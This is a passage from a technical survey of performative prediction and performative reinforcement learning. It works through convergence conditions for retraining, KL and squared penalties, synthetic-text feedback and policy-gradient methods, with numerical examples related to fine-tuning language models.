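Finding the optimum is also hard in general. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the performative risk can be concave, like an upside-down bowl, even when all the conditions for convergence hold. The two-group example at s = 0.8 is such a case. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that step-by-step methods are certain to reach the optimum only if the performative risk is convex.

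### Partial training and small samples

The theorem assumes that each round finds the exact best model for unlimited data, but real fine-tuning runs stop early. If the company in the two-group example takes one gradient step of size η per release, each round multiplies the distance from ½ by 1 − 2η(1 − s). With η = 0.25, the factor is 0.75 for s = 0.5 and 1.25 for s = 1.5, compared with 0.5 and 1.5 under exact retraining. Smaller steps slow both convergence and divergence, but the threshold between them stays at s = 1.

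Full retraining can overshoot when people react against the model, as drivers do when they avoid a route that a forecast has made popular. With s = −1.5 and a start of 0.6, it gives 0.35, 0.725 and 0.1625, with wider swings each time. The gradient step multiplies the distance from the stable point by −0.25 and quickly settles. Cautious updates therefore stop oscillation but not runaway growth. Perdomo and colleagues could prove convergence for very small gradient steps only when ε was below μ/(L + μ), and they asked whether such steps need a stricter limit than μ/L. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) summarises later analyses that prove convergence up to μ/L.

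Limited data add noise that the feedback loop amplifies. Kabra and Patel study a case in which the average outcome shifts by a fraction s of the model's prediction and each round uses N fresh samples. The model never settles exactly. The variance of its distance from the stable point approaches σ²/(N(1 − s²)) per dimension, where σ² is the variance of a single observation. For the two-group example near the midpoint, with 1,000 users per round, the typical error is about 0.016 without feedback, 0.026 at s = 0.8 and 0.05 at s = 0.95. Slowly increasing the sample size removes the error in the long run, as does penalizing movement away from the previous model with a penalty that increases each round.

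The sample sizes in the original paper don't help much with language data. Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be below half the usual threshold and the number of samples to grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. This is a worst-case requirement, and the two-group example shows that a loop in which only a few quantities matter can need far fewer samples.

### Neural networks

No neural network's loss is strongly convex in its weights. A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, but a network has many equally good settings of its weights, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights without changing the output. Sensitivity to the weights is also the wrong measure of how users respond to a model, since they never see the weights.

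Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, moved both assumptions from parameters to predictions. Common losses are convex in a model's predictions even when they are not convex in its weights. If the loss is strongly convex in the predictions with constant μ, its gradient there never exceeds M, and the data respond weakly enough, each round multiplies the distance between predictions by at most

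√(Cε) · M/μ.

Here ε measures how far the data move per unit of change in the predictions, and C limits how much rarer any input can become after a release. If the factor is below 1, retraining converges to one set of stable predictions, though different weights may produce them.

Mofakhami and colleagues define ε using the χ² divergence, which is stricter than the earth mover's distance. It is finite only if the two distributions have the same support, so it already requires the common support of the previous section. They show that the strictness is necessary by constructing a problem in which, if ε is defined with the earth mover's distance instead, retraining alternates between two models forever, however small ε is.

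This result requires that the average of any two models in the class also be in the class, which is not true of neural networks of a fixed size. For these networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result, and only for squared error. Retraining brings the predictions within some distance of the stable ones, and that distance depends on how closely the network can approximate the best predictor. The factor must also be below ½ instead of below 1.

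The researchers tested this on credit data, using a neural network with six hidden units. Whenever the model rejected a simulated applicant, the simulation redrew some of that applicant's features at random, a rule the researchers had shown to satisfy their assumptions. Retraining converged where the theory predicted it would. The experiment illustrates the theorem but provides little evidence about how real people respond.

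A language model's usual training loss makes these conditions even harder to meet. Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Its gradient is 1/p in size, so M is finite only if the model never gives a very low probability to something people write. There are also so many possible answers that a rare one may have effectively zero probability. The theorem therefore supports the general expectation that loops with weak feedback settle, but it can't be used to calculate a threshold for a deployed assistant.

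Real responses may also be discontinuous, as when people put up with an assistant until its quality falls below some level and then cancel. No finite ε describes such a response. In an extreme example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 if it is above. Under squared loss, no stable prediction exists, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo cite a real jump in Wisconsin, where schools offered help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating was below a cutoff. Pupils just below the cutoff graduated much more often than those just above it.

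### Averaging over rounds

In the alternating case, the predictions settle down if each model is trained on all the data collected so far. The best prediction under squared loss is then the average of all past outcomes. If the first prediction is 0, and the outcome is 1 when the prediction is ½ or lower and 0 otherwise, the later predictions are 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on, approaching ½. There is still no single stable prediction, because the outcome at ½ is 1. But if a company picked one of these models at random for each period, almost no fixed prediction would do better on the resulting data.

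Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this. Their theorem uses regret, a quantity from online learning. Regret is the total loss of a sequence of models minus the loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks to zero. For any such algorithm, a uniform random choice among the models it has produced is approximately stable, and the approximation improves as the average regret falls. The proof needs little more than the definitions, because the stability of a random mixture is also defined by comparing the models' loss on their own data with the loss of the best fixed model on those data. It requires no assumption about how people respond.

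A single stable model is much harder to guarantee. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one above the threshold is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known. Their own theorem avoids this difficulty by allowing a mixture of models.

Retraining on only the latest round is not a no-regret algorithm. In the alternating case, its loss is 1 in every round, while a fixed prediction of ½ would have had a loss of ¼. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is convex in the parameters, and so is retraining on all past data for squared or log loss in the settings that Farina and Perdomo cover. Neural networks again don't meet these conditions. A stable mixture also isn't necessarily good. In the two-group example with s = 1.5, a long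 run of models that serve only the people who want detail is stable.

Old data can also help retraining settle on a single stable model. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that the existing convergence rates are the best possible for methods that use only the latest data, and that retraining on a mix of datasets from earlier rounds converges on a wider range of problems. The previous section recommended keeping old prompts so that no kind of prompt disappears, and this result is a second reason to keep them.

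Averaging, though, does not stop a runaway any more than small steps do. If the company in the two-group example trains on a pool of all rounds with s = 1.5, the setting's distance from ½ still grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, until one group has gone.

### Users who take time to respond

To allow for people who are still adjusting when the next round begins, Brown and colleagues replace the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next data distribution as a function of both the current one and the deployed model. They measure sensitivity to the two together: if the current distributions and the models differ by amounts W and D, the next distributions may differ by at most ε(W + D). Retraining then converges if

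ε · (1 + L/μ) < 1.

When L = μ, the threshold for ε falls from 1 to ½. Brown and colleagues give an example that shows the stricter condition is needed. In it, the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the current outcome and θ is the model. Retraining sets θ to d, so each round multiplies the difference between successive outcomes by 2ε. At ε = 0.6 the loop diverges, although 0.6 would have been safe under the original theorem.

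The condition is stricter because the total response is larger, not because slow users make the loop more fragile. If a company kept one model in place indefinitely, a change to that model would eventually move the data by up to ε/(1 − ε) per unit of change in the model, because each round's shift carries over into the next. Substituting ε/(1 − ε) for ε in the original condition gives exactly ε(1 + L/μ) < 1.

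A delay in users' responses does not by itself change the threshold for convergence. Brown and colleagues consider several groups of users, some of whom respond to the latest release and others to older ones, and prove that retraining still converges whenever ε is below μ/L. They also compare retraining every round with waiting until all the groups have responded to the latest release. In their simulation with three groups, waiting required fewer training runs but took longer overall.

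Slow responses make a loop harder to diagnose. In the two-group example, if only a fraction c of the gap between the current share and p(θ) closes in each round, the distance from ½ is multiplied by 1 − c(1 − s) per round, and the threshold is still s = 1. With s = 1.5 and c = 0.1, the factor is 1.05, and the distance takes about 14 rounds to double. The loop would look nearly stable to a company that examined three or four releases, even though it will eventually drive out one of the groups.

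Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They recommend reading their guarantees as conditional statements.

### Changes from outside

People also change what they ask for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as the start of a school term or a new programming language. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data in round t as a mixture,

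(1 − α)·d(θ) + α·P,

in which d(θ) responds to the model, P does not, and both α and P may change from round to round. If α never falls below some minimum, convergence requires only that ε be below μ/((1 − α)L) at that minimum. Data that the model can't influence therefore make the loop more stable. With s = 1.5 in the two-group example, half of the data coming from an unaffected source lowers the effective reaction to 0.75, and retraining settles. A stock of old prompts, or prompts from paid crowdworkers, can play the part of P.

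The drawback is that the stable point now depends on the outside source, and feedback amplifies the effect of any change in that source. Suppose 60 per cent of the outside users want detail. Without feedback, the mixture's stable setting would be 0.55. With s = 1.5 and α = ½, it is 0.7, because the model's own effect adds to the outside users' preference for detail.

If P keeps drifting, the stable point keeps moving and retraining lags behind it. Lee and Zrnic compare the company's losses with those of a company that always deployed the current stable model. The extra loss grows with the total distance the stable point has moved, divided by one minus the contraction factor. In the example the factor is 0.75, so if the stable setting moves steadily, the deployed setting trails it by the distance it moves in four rounds.

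### Strong rating feedback

The two-group example turns on who arrives. When people's ratings or behaviour adapt to the model instead, Hardt finds that retraining can cope with feedback of any strength, given a suitable penalty. In the watch-time example from the previous section, let f*(x) be the quality of video x and f(x) the deployed prediction of how long people will watch it. The average time they do watch is a·f*(x) + b·f(x), because the platform gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place. Retraining minimises squared error plus a penalty δ·f(x)², which gives

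f_next = (a·f* + b·f)/(1 + δ).

As before, changes in which videos people see make no difference under common support. Unless it starts at the fixed point, the loop converges if and only if |b| < 1 + δ. Whatever the starting predictions, the limit is a·f*/(1 + δ − b), a multiple of the true quality f*. Hardt calls f* a stable signal.

Suppose two videos have quality 1 and 2, but the first model predicts 2 and 1. Let a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, so that the prediction has nine times as much weight as quality, and let δ = 0. One round of retraining changes the predictions to 1.9 and 1.1. After seven rounds the better video has the higher prediction, and with further retraining the predictions converge to the true values, 1 and 2.

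With b = 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit and the worse video stays ahead. With a penalty of δ = 1, the better video is ahead after seven rounds, and the predictions settle at 0.2 and 0.4. The ranking is right, but the penalty makes both predictions too low by half, since people would in fact watch for 0.4 and 0.8.

Hardt shows how to correct the scale. Under constant feedback, the change from one model to the next is multiplied by b/(1 + δ) every round, so the company can work out b from three successive models and then use b to calculate the stable point of the unpenalised problem. In the two-group example, the settings 0.6, 0.55 and 0.525 differ by 0.05 and then 0.025, and the ratio of 0.5 is the reaction s. The method fails if the outside world changes between rounds, because the ratio then reflects both feedback and drift.

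When b is above 1, the calculation can also give a performatively stable point that nobody should want to deploy. With a = 0.1 and b = 1.5, for example, the unpenalised stable point is −0.2 times the quality, so it ranks the worse video first.

Dividing the predictions by their overall size before each release also controls the scale, and is reasonable if only the ranking matters. Hardt proves that, for any positive b, the deployed predictions then turn toward the true signal. The tangent of half the angle between the two shrinks by at least a fraction b/(a + b) each round.

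Ranking by quality depends on feedback being equally strong for everything. Suppose b is 0.9 for the video of quality 1 and 0.5 for the video of quality 2, with a = 0.1 and no penalty. The stable predictions are then 1 and 0.4, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt's paper covers this case and notes that the stable point need not be a multiple of the signal. An assistant may well face such differences in feedback strength, since people probably defer to it more on unfamiliar topics than on their own work.

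Fine-tuning with a KL penalty can follow a similar recursion if ratings depend on the deployed policy. Suppose raters come to prefer answers that the assistant gives more often than its reference did, so that the reward is a·r*(x,y) + b·ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where r* is the rating without feedback. With KL weight τ, the per-prompt solution then multiplies ln(π/π₀) by b/τ each round and adds a·r*/τ, up to a constant. The loop converges when |b| is below τ, so τ corresponds to 1 + δ.

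If two responses start out equally likely, with r* equal to 1 and 0, a = 1, b = 0.5 and τ = 1, the better response's probability is 0.73 after one round and 0.82 after two, and it approaches 0.88. With τ = 0.5, it approaches 1. The logarithm is only a convenient guess about how raters adapt, and establishing the form and size of any such effect would take experiments with real raters.

The penalty can make an unstable loop settle only if it holds the model to a fixed reference. In the two-group example, a penalty of δ(θ − ½)² changes the factor from s to s/(1 + δ), so δ = 1 makes the loop settle even at s = 1.5. If a company instead resets the reference to the previous release, θₜ, each time it retrains, the penalty is δ(θ − θₜ)² and the factor is (s + δ)/(1 + δ). That is below 1 only when s is, so the penalty slows a runaway without stopping it.

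### Text written by earlier models

The same reasoning applies when a model trains on text that its predecessors wrote, with human writing as the stable signal. In Hardt's result from the previous section, an even mix of the two halves the model's distance from the human distribution each round. In general, if a fraction λ of each round's training text comes from the latest model and the rest is new human text, the distance after t rounds is λ^t times its initial value, assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit. Even if 90 per cent of the text is synthetic, the distance falls below a tenth of its initial value after 22 rounds.

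The error can still vanish if the human share shrinks over time, as long as it does not shrink too fast. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its initial value, which goes to zero. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half of its initial value. In general, the error vanishes only if the human shares add up to infinity.

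If λ = 1 and the model trains only on its own output, the formula predicts no change. But with finite samples, the output will miss some rare phrasings by chance, so the next model has no examples of them to learn from. Hardt cites several studies in which repeated training on generated text lost part of the distribution this way, and others in which fresh or accumulated human text kept the loop stable.

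## Performative reinforcement learning and its reach to language models

The theorems in the previous section concern predictive models. Fine-tuning instead rewards a policy for the responses it chooses, and in a conversation each response affects the next message. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the definitions of stable and optimal models to this setting and proves that retraining converges. Fine-tuning fits this framework with a small change of notation, but the convergence theorem requires a very strong penalty, which is also of a different kind from the KL penalty that developers use.

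### Rewards and transitions that respond to the policy

A Markov decision process has states s, actions a, a reward r(s,a), a transition rule P for the next state, and a starting distribution. A discount γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. Mandal and colleagues let the released policy π change the rewards to r_π and the transitions to P_π, but keep the starting distribution fixed. They define stable and optimal policies as before, with r_π and P_π replacing d(π).

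Their smallest example has one state and two actions, like a single prompt with two possible responses, *a* and *b*. If the assistant gives *a* with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for *a* and ½ + εθ for *b*, so people value *b* more the more often they see *a*. Always giving *b* is stable and has an average reward of ½. Giving *a* in a quarter of responses raises the average reward to ½ + ε/8, because seeing *a* occasionally makes people rate *b* more highly.

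### Why a penalty makes retraining converge

The proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure. For each state and action, u(s,a) is the expected number of times that the process visits s and takes a, with later visits discounted. The total reward is then the sum of u(s,a)·r(s,a). The visits have to balance, so u must satisfy one equation for each state:

visits to s = probability of starting in s + γ · (expected arrivals in s from other visits).

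Any nonnegative u that satisfies these equations belongs to a policy, which gives action a the probability u(s,a)/Σ u(s,b). Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a point in a region with flat faces. The reward is linear in u, so the best point is usually a corner, and a tiny change in the rewards can make a distant corner the best one. Retraining could then jump back and forth forever, as it did with the straight-line loss in the previous section. To prevent this, Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty and maximise

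Σ u(s,a)·r(s,a) − (λ/2) · Σ u(s,a)²,

where λ sets the penalty's strength. (This λ is unrelated to the share of synthetic text.)

Convergence is easy to prove when only the rewards respond to the policy. Completing the square shows that the best occupancy measure u is the point of the convex feasible region nearest to r/λ. Projecting two points onto a convex region never moves them further apart. So if rewards change by at most ε_r per unit of change in u, each round multiplies the distance between two occupancy measures by at most ε_r/λ, and retraining converges when λ exceeds ε_r.

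If the transitions respond too, the region itself moves from round to round, and this argument fails. Mandal and colleagues turn to the dual problem, which attaches a multiplier to each state's balance equation and whose domain does not move. They show that the multipliers converge and carry the result back to u. The detour makes the condition much stricter:

λ > 12 · |S|^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5|S|·ε_p) / (1−γ)⁴,

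where |S| is the number of states and ε_p limits how far the transitions move per unit of change in u.

### Fine-tuning as a three-step process

Because the starting distribution is fixed, it can't represent prompts that respond to the policy. A dummy start state solves this. From it, whatever action the policy takes, the process moves to prompt x with probability d(π)(x). The policy then chooses a whole response y, earns r(x,y), and the process moves to an end state that it never leaves and that earns nothing. The value of a policy is

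γ · Σ d(π)(x) · Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y),

which is the average reward under the policy's own prompts, times a constant. Stable and optimal policies are then the ones defined in the first section, apart from the penalty.

The framework allows this construction because only a transition responds to the policy. It requires finitely many states and actions, which holds if prompts and responses have a maximum length. The sensitivity assumption is more restrictive than it looks, because a prompt's entries in u are γ·d(x)·π(y|x), which are tiny if the prompt is rare. For a prompt with a share of one in a million and γ = 0.5, switching the assistant from one answer to another moves u by only 0.0000007. If the new answer makes the news and shifts one percentage point of all traffic from one kind of prompt to another, ε_p has to be at least 20,000.

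With limited data, the theorem also requires the log to cover the next policy. The best policy for the new environment must reach each state and take each action there at most B times as often as the deployed policy does. In the three-step process the prompt's frequency cancels, so B limits only how much more likely a response to a given prompt can become. KL fine-tuning meets this requirement when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the reference is fixed, because each policy's probabilities are then within a factor exp(1/τ) of the reference's. B is therefore at most exp(2/τ), or 7.4 at τ = 1. The squared penalty gives no such limit.

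### What the constant demands

For 1,000 states and γ = 0.5, |S|^(5/2)/(1−γ)⁴ is about 5 × 10⁸, so the penalty λ must exceed about 5 × 10⁸ times ε before the theorem's numerical constants are included. Those constants raise the threshold to about 3 × 10¹⁰ times ε_p.

With a penalty that large, retraining is certain to converge, but to a policy that almost ignores the ratings. Suppose ε_p = 0.001, so that λ is 3 × 10⁷, and a prompt that makes up 0.1 per cent of all prompts has two responses with rewards 1 and 0. The best policy gives the better response a probability of 0.50003. The choice of γ is arbitrary here because no reward follows the response, but lowering it would reduce λ by at most a factor of 16.

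There are far more than 1,000 possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion prompts of just two tokens, which makes |S|^(5/2) about 3 × 10²³. A company could treat each kind of prompt as one state instead, but the theorem would then assume the same distribution of responses for every prompt of that kind.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper's simulation suggests it is very conservative. In a grid world, one agent steers an actor towards a goal while others, who respond to its policy, may override its moves. With γ = 0.9, retraining converged at λ = 1 when the others responded smoothly. Even for a grid of one cell, the theorem would guarantee convergence at λ = 1 only if 2ε_r + 5|S|ε_p were below 0.00001. Retraining did fail when the others responded very sharply or when λ was too small, so the theorem identifies the right quantities but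 not the values at which retraining starts to fail.

Mandal and colleagues also bound how far the stable policy's reward can fall below the optimal policy's, but this guarantee is no more useful. For 1,000 states, two actions and γ = 0.5, the bound is about 3 × 10⁶ · ε^(2/3), again ignoring constants, so ε would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹² for the bound to guarantee a gap under 0.1.

### Replacing states with features

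*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* tries to remove the dependence on the number of states. It assumes that D known features describe each pair of state and action, and that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. For prompts and responses, the features could be the numbers a network computes in an inner layer. The penalty applies to the square of the policy's average feature vector. Retraining converges if λ exceeds a constant times

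ε_θ + αγ√D · ε_μ,

where ε_θ and ε_μ are the sensitivities of the reward and transition parameters, and α depends on γ and on the size of the features. The response of the transitions must also stay below a fixed limit, which no value of λ can raise. For a table of 1,000 states with two actions and γ = 0.5, the required penalty falls from the order of 5 × 10⁸ times ε to the order of 1,400 times ε.

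This progress depends on the assumption that any two different occupancy measures have clearly different average features, which undoes most of the progress for large state spaces. If the environment doesn't respond to the policy, the occupancy measures fill a region of |S|·(|A|−1) dimensions, where |A| is the number of actions. Averaging the features maps this region linearly into D dimensions, so if D is smaller, some distinct policies share the same average features and the assumption fails. The region has the same number of dimensions when the environment responds smoothly to the policy. With 1,000 prompts and two responses each, at least 1,000 features are needed, so the theorem still depends on the number of states through D. Without the assumption, the paper notes, retraining may reach an occupancy measure that has the same average features as the stable one but is not stable.

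When the company has only a sample of conversations, the theorem also requires a coverage condition, which is milder than the one for tables. The average features of the best policy for the new environment must lie in directions that the deployed policy's data cover well. A company could meet this condition without having logged the best response to every prompt, as long as it had logged responses with similar features. The number of samples needed per round grows like D⁵/((1−γ)²δ⁴), where δ is the permitted distance from the stable point. With D = 100 features, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, that is 4 × 10¹⁴ conversations, ignoring constants.

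### The squared penalty and the prompt mix

In the three-step process, the squared penalty makes the best policy depend on which prompts arrive. Substituting u(x,y) = γ·d(x)·π(y|x) into the objective gives, for prompt x,

γ·d(x) · [ Σ π(y|x)·r(x,y) − (λγ·d(x)/2) · Σ π(y|x)² ].

The factor outside the bracket doesn't affect the best policy, but the d(x) inside it does, because it makes the strength of the penalty on each prompt proportional to the prompt's frequency. For two responses with rewards 1 and 0, the best policy gives the better one a probability of ½ + 1/(2λγ·d(x)), or 1 if that is greater than 1. The table sets λγ = 4 and compares this probability with the one under a KL penalty with τ = 1 and a reference that gives both responses equal probability.

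| Share of the prompt | Better response, squared penalty | Better response, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.639 | 0.731 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.731 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.731 |

The squared penalty is therefore weakest on rare prompts, where the company has the fewest ratings and the learned reward is least reliable. It also pulls the policy towards giving every possible response the same probability, which would make a language model produce random strings of tokens. Mandal and colleagues chose the squared form for simplicity and expect their results to extend to other strongly convex penalties. The penalty depends on the prompt mix because it squares the occupancy measure u. A KL penalty on the same u gives the usual per-prompt solution, since the policy can't change how often each prompt arrives within a round.

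The squared penalty can create a feedback loop that a KL penalty would not have. Suppose better answers attract more prompts of this kind, so that the prompts' share is ½ + 3·(p − ¾), clipped to the range 0 to 1, where p is the better response's probability. Starting from p = 0.76, retraining with λγ = 4 moves p to 0.74, 0.77, 0.72 and 0.81 in successive rounds, and p ends up alternating between 1 and 0.625. With the KL penalty, p is 0.731 after one round and stays there.

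With a KL penalty, retraining also converges under a much weaker condition when ratings respond to the policy. Let the distance between two policies be the sum of the absolute differences in their response probabilities on the prompt where that sum is largest. Suppose a release can change any reward by at most ε_r times this distance. By Pinsker's inequality, the solution π ∝ π₀·exp(r/τ) moves by at most 1/τ times the largest change in reward. Each round then multiplies the distance between two policies by at most ε_r/τ, so retraining converges if τ is above ε_r. This condition doesn't depend on the number of prompts or on how strongly the prompt mix responds, as long as every prompt keeps appearing.

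The argument extends to conversations of several turns. The reward for a response is then its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, which depends on how people reply. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a release can change the distribution of the next message by at most ε_P times the distance between the policies. The condition becomes

τ > [ ε_r + γ·ε_P / (2(1−γ)) ] / (1−γ).

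With γ = 0.5 and both sensitivities equal to ε, the threshold is 3ε. This can't be compared directly with 5 × 10⁸ε, because the two conditions measure distance differently. The KL version requires that people respond mildly to a change on any prompt, but a prompt's rarity alone doesn't make this requirement stricter. It also assumes that the policy can treat each prompt separately, that the company finds the exact optimum, and that the reference stays fixed.

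### Users who adjust gradually

In the original framework, the environment responds fully and at once. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) instead lets each round's rewards and transitions depend on the previous round's as well as on the policy, and gives a chatbot's users as an example. The memory, h, is the fraction of a difference between two environments that can carry over into the next round. The paper compares three ways of retraining, all with the squared penalty.

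The first method retrains every round. The second leaves a policy in place for k rounds and retrains only on data from the last of them, by which time people have largely adjusted. The formulas give 137 rounds of training for the first method when h = 0.9, γ = 0.5, the target distance is 0.1, and there are 1,000 states and two actions. If the effect of the old environment has to shrink a hundredfold before each update, the second method needs only four training runs but 44 rounds of waiting for each, a total of 176 rounds. Waiting therefore reduces computation but doesn't save time, as Brown and colleagues found for predictive models. It also weakens the condition on λ when people respond little to the newest policy but have long memories.

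The third method also waits k rounds, but trains on data from all of them, using more from recent rounds. With h = 0.9, each round needs as little as a tenth of the data. This method reached its final policy fastest over 20 runs with k = 3 in a grid world like the earlier one. The advantage should also help companies with few ratings per release, but the condition on λ is still of the order of |S|^(5/2).

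### Random mixtures of policies

The mixtures of Farina and Perdomo, which are stable however people respond, carry over to reinforcement learning only in part. Mandal studies an algorithm that updates each state separately:

πₜ₊₁(y|x) ∝ πₜ(y|x) · exp( η·wₜ(x)·Qₜ(x,y) ),

where wₜ(x) is the share of visits to x, Qₜ is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and η is a step size. This is a round of KL fine-tuning with the previous release as the reference and a penalty of 1/(η·wₜ(x)), which is smaller for common prompts. Without any assumption about how the environment responds, a random choice among the resulting policies approaches local stability, which means that no change to the responses improves the reward when the visits to each state keep their present weights.

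For single responses, local stability is the same as ordinary stability, because a policy's answers don't affect which prompts arrive in the same round. A company that updates in small steps from each release could therefore, in principle, reach a stable mixture of policies however abruptly people respond. But for 1,000 prompts with two responses each and γ = 0.5, the guarantee requires about 550,000 releases to come within 0.1 of stability. Mandal also assumes that the environment responds to the particular policy drawn from the mixture. If a company drew a new policy for every conversation, people would respond to their overall experience of the assistant, which this model excludes.

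When conversations have several turns, a policy can be locally stable without being globally stable. In one example, a conversation has two turns, the assistant responds in one of two styles in each, and it earns a reward only if the conversation survives both. One style is always safe, and the other ends the conversation half the time. Which style is safe depends on the policy, and people switch to whichever arrangement suits the deployed policy worse. If the company mixes policies that choose the styles almost evenly, each arrangement holds half the time, and a conversation survives with probability 0.75² ≈ 0.56. Committing to one style in only one turn doesn't help on average. Using the same style in both turns gives a survival probability of 1 under one arrangement and 0.25 under the other, or 0.625 on average. The mixture is therefore locally stable, even though a consistent style would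 do better. Mandal proves that in such cases every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

If the transitions always stay within a distance ε_P of some reference, an unweighted version of the algorithm gets within γε_P/(1−γ)³ of global stability. At γ = 0.9 this bound is 900·ε_P. No policy's value can exceed 10, so the bound is informative only when ε_P is below about 0.011. Mandal calls a shortfall proportional to ε_P unavoidable, but the proof covers only learners that have seen a limited number of conversations. With unlimited data, the proven minimum shortfall is proportional to ε_P².

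Mixtures may also help find a single stable model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that a stable mixture of predictive models can be converted into one stable predictor if the loss is well-behaved and similar predictions induce similar data.

### Algorithms for performatively optimal policies

Retraining looks for the best policy for the current environment, so at best it finds a stable one. An algorithm for the optimal policy also has to account for how a release changes the environment. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive the slope of the reward that each policy earns in its own environment. In the three-step process, and leaving out the factor γ, it is

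Σ d(x)·Σ ∇π(y|x)·r(x,y) + Σ d(x)·Σ π(y|x)·∇r(x,y) + Σ ∇d(x)·R(x),

where ∇ is the change with respect to the policy's parameters and R(x) is the policy's average reward on prompt x. The first sum is what ordinary fine-tuning follows. The second reflects changes in ratings. The third is positive when a change brings in more of the prompts on which the policy already scores well, and an algorithm that follows it is steering. In the two-group example with s = 0.8, this steering term is four times as large as the ordinary one and points the opposite way, which is why the optimum lies at the edge and retraining settles in the middle.

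To estimate the extra terms, a company needs a model of how its users respond. Basu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges for softmax policies when rewards are linear and transitions follow an exponential family, a standard class of distributions. After a number of iterations proportional to |S||A|², the policy's value is within δ + 1/(1−γ) of the optimal one, where δ is a chosen accuracy. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy's value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so every policy meets this guarantee. The algorithm earned clearly more than stability-seeking methods in the paper's simulations, and these are better evidence for it than the theorem is.

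In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) estimate how reward changes with the policy, without modelling the users. They deploy slightly altered copies of the current policy, measure the reward each one earns once its environment has responded, and estimate the slope from the differences. The policy then moves a small step towards the best policy for that slope, while every response keeps a minimum probability. They penalise negative entropy, the average of log π, and adding τ·log π₀ to the reward turns this into the KL penalty. Because rewards must stay within fixed limits, the reference policy π₀ can't give any response a vanishingly small probability.

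Their theorem is the first to guarantee an approximately optimal policy to any desired accuracy, but it assumes that the environment responds smoothly and that the process visits every state with at least some probability D_min under every policy. For an assistant, the second assumption means common support with a fixed minimum share, so the algorithm could shrink a group of users to that minimum but not drive it away entirely. The penalty must also outweigh the environment's response. The penalty's weight appears on both sides of that condition, so increasing it doesn't always help. With 1,000 equally common prompts, two responses each and γ = 0.5, no penalty is large enough unless the sensitivity of the transitions is below about 5 × 10⁻¹².

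Reaching an accuracy of δ takes about 1/δ⁴ policy evaluations, or 10,000 for δ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Each evaluation requires releasing a policy and giving people time to adjust to it. At one a month, 10,000 evaluations would take more than 800 years. A company could run many evaluations at once in separate populations, but only if people in one population didn't hear about the assistant from people in another.

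Chen and Huang call the optimal policy the desired one and the stable policy suboptimal. For an assistant, whether the optimal policy is preferable depends on whose reward counts, because its higher value may come from steering what users ask.

### Contexts that depend on history

Another approach keeps the environment fixed and includes people's reactions in the state. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) studies episodes in which a context, such as a user's willingness to answer, depends on everything that has happened so far. In its example, a recommender system asks people to rate items, and more engaged people are more likely to answer. After each question, a person's engagement is multiplied by a factor α, then rises or falls depending on whether they liked the item. With α = 0.9, the effect of one bad item falls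 below a tenth of its initial size after 22 more questions.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Tennenholtz and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the context depends only on a discounted sum of features of past steps. Their algorithm's total shortfall against the best policy grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. The bound also grows with the cube of the episode's length, so a 20-step episode contributes a factor of 8,000.

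If an episode covers a person's whole history with an assistant, this model can describe someone who becomes frustrated and leaves. Because the environment is fixed, the learner looks for the best policy taking those reactions into account, so there is no distinction between stable and optimal policies within an episode. But each new episode begins in a state that earlier policies did not influence. The model therefore leaves out people who never try the assistant because of its reputation, and people who arrive with habits learned from others.

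### What the theorems leave out

No theorem in this literature covers a network that shares its weights across prompts and responses. Mandal and colleagues point out that with general function approximation a stable policy might not exist. The linear version doesn't cover shared-weight networks because it needs enough features to distinguish every policy. The KL argument above doesn't cover them either, because when training has to trade off performance between prompts, the network will change with the mix of prompts.

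The theorems also assume that the company observes the reward directly, sometimes with noise. In fine-tuning, a reward model usually learns the reward from comparisons, and its errors depend on which prompts the last release attracted. A proof for this setting would have to track the reward model's error and the users' response jointly. The theorems' coverage conditions also exclude cases where some kinds of prompt disappear altogether.

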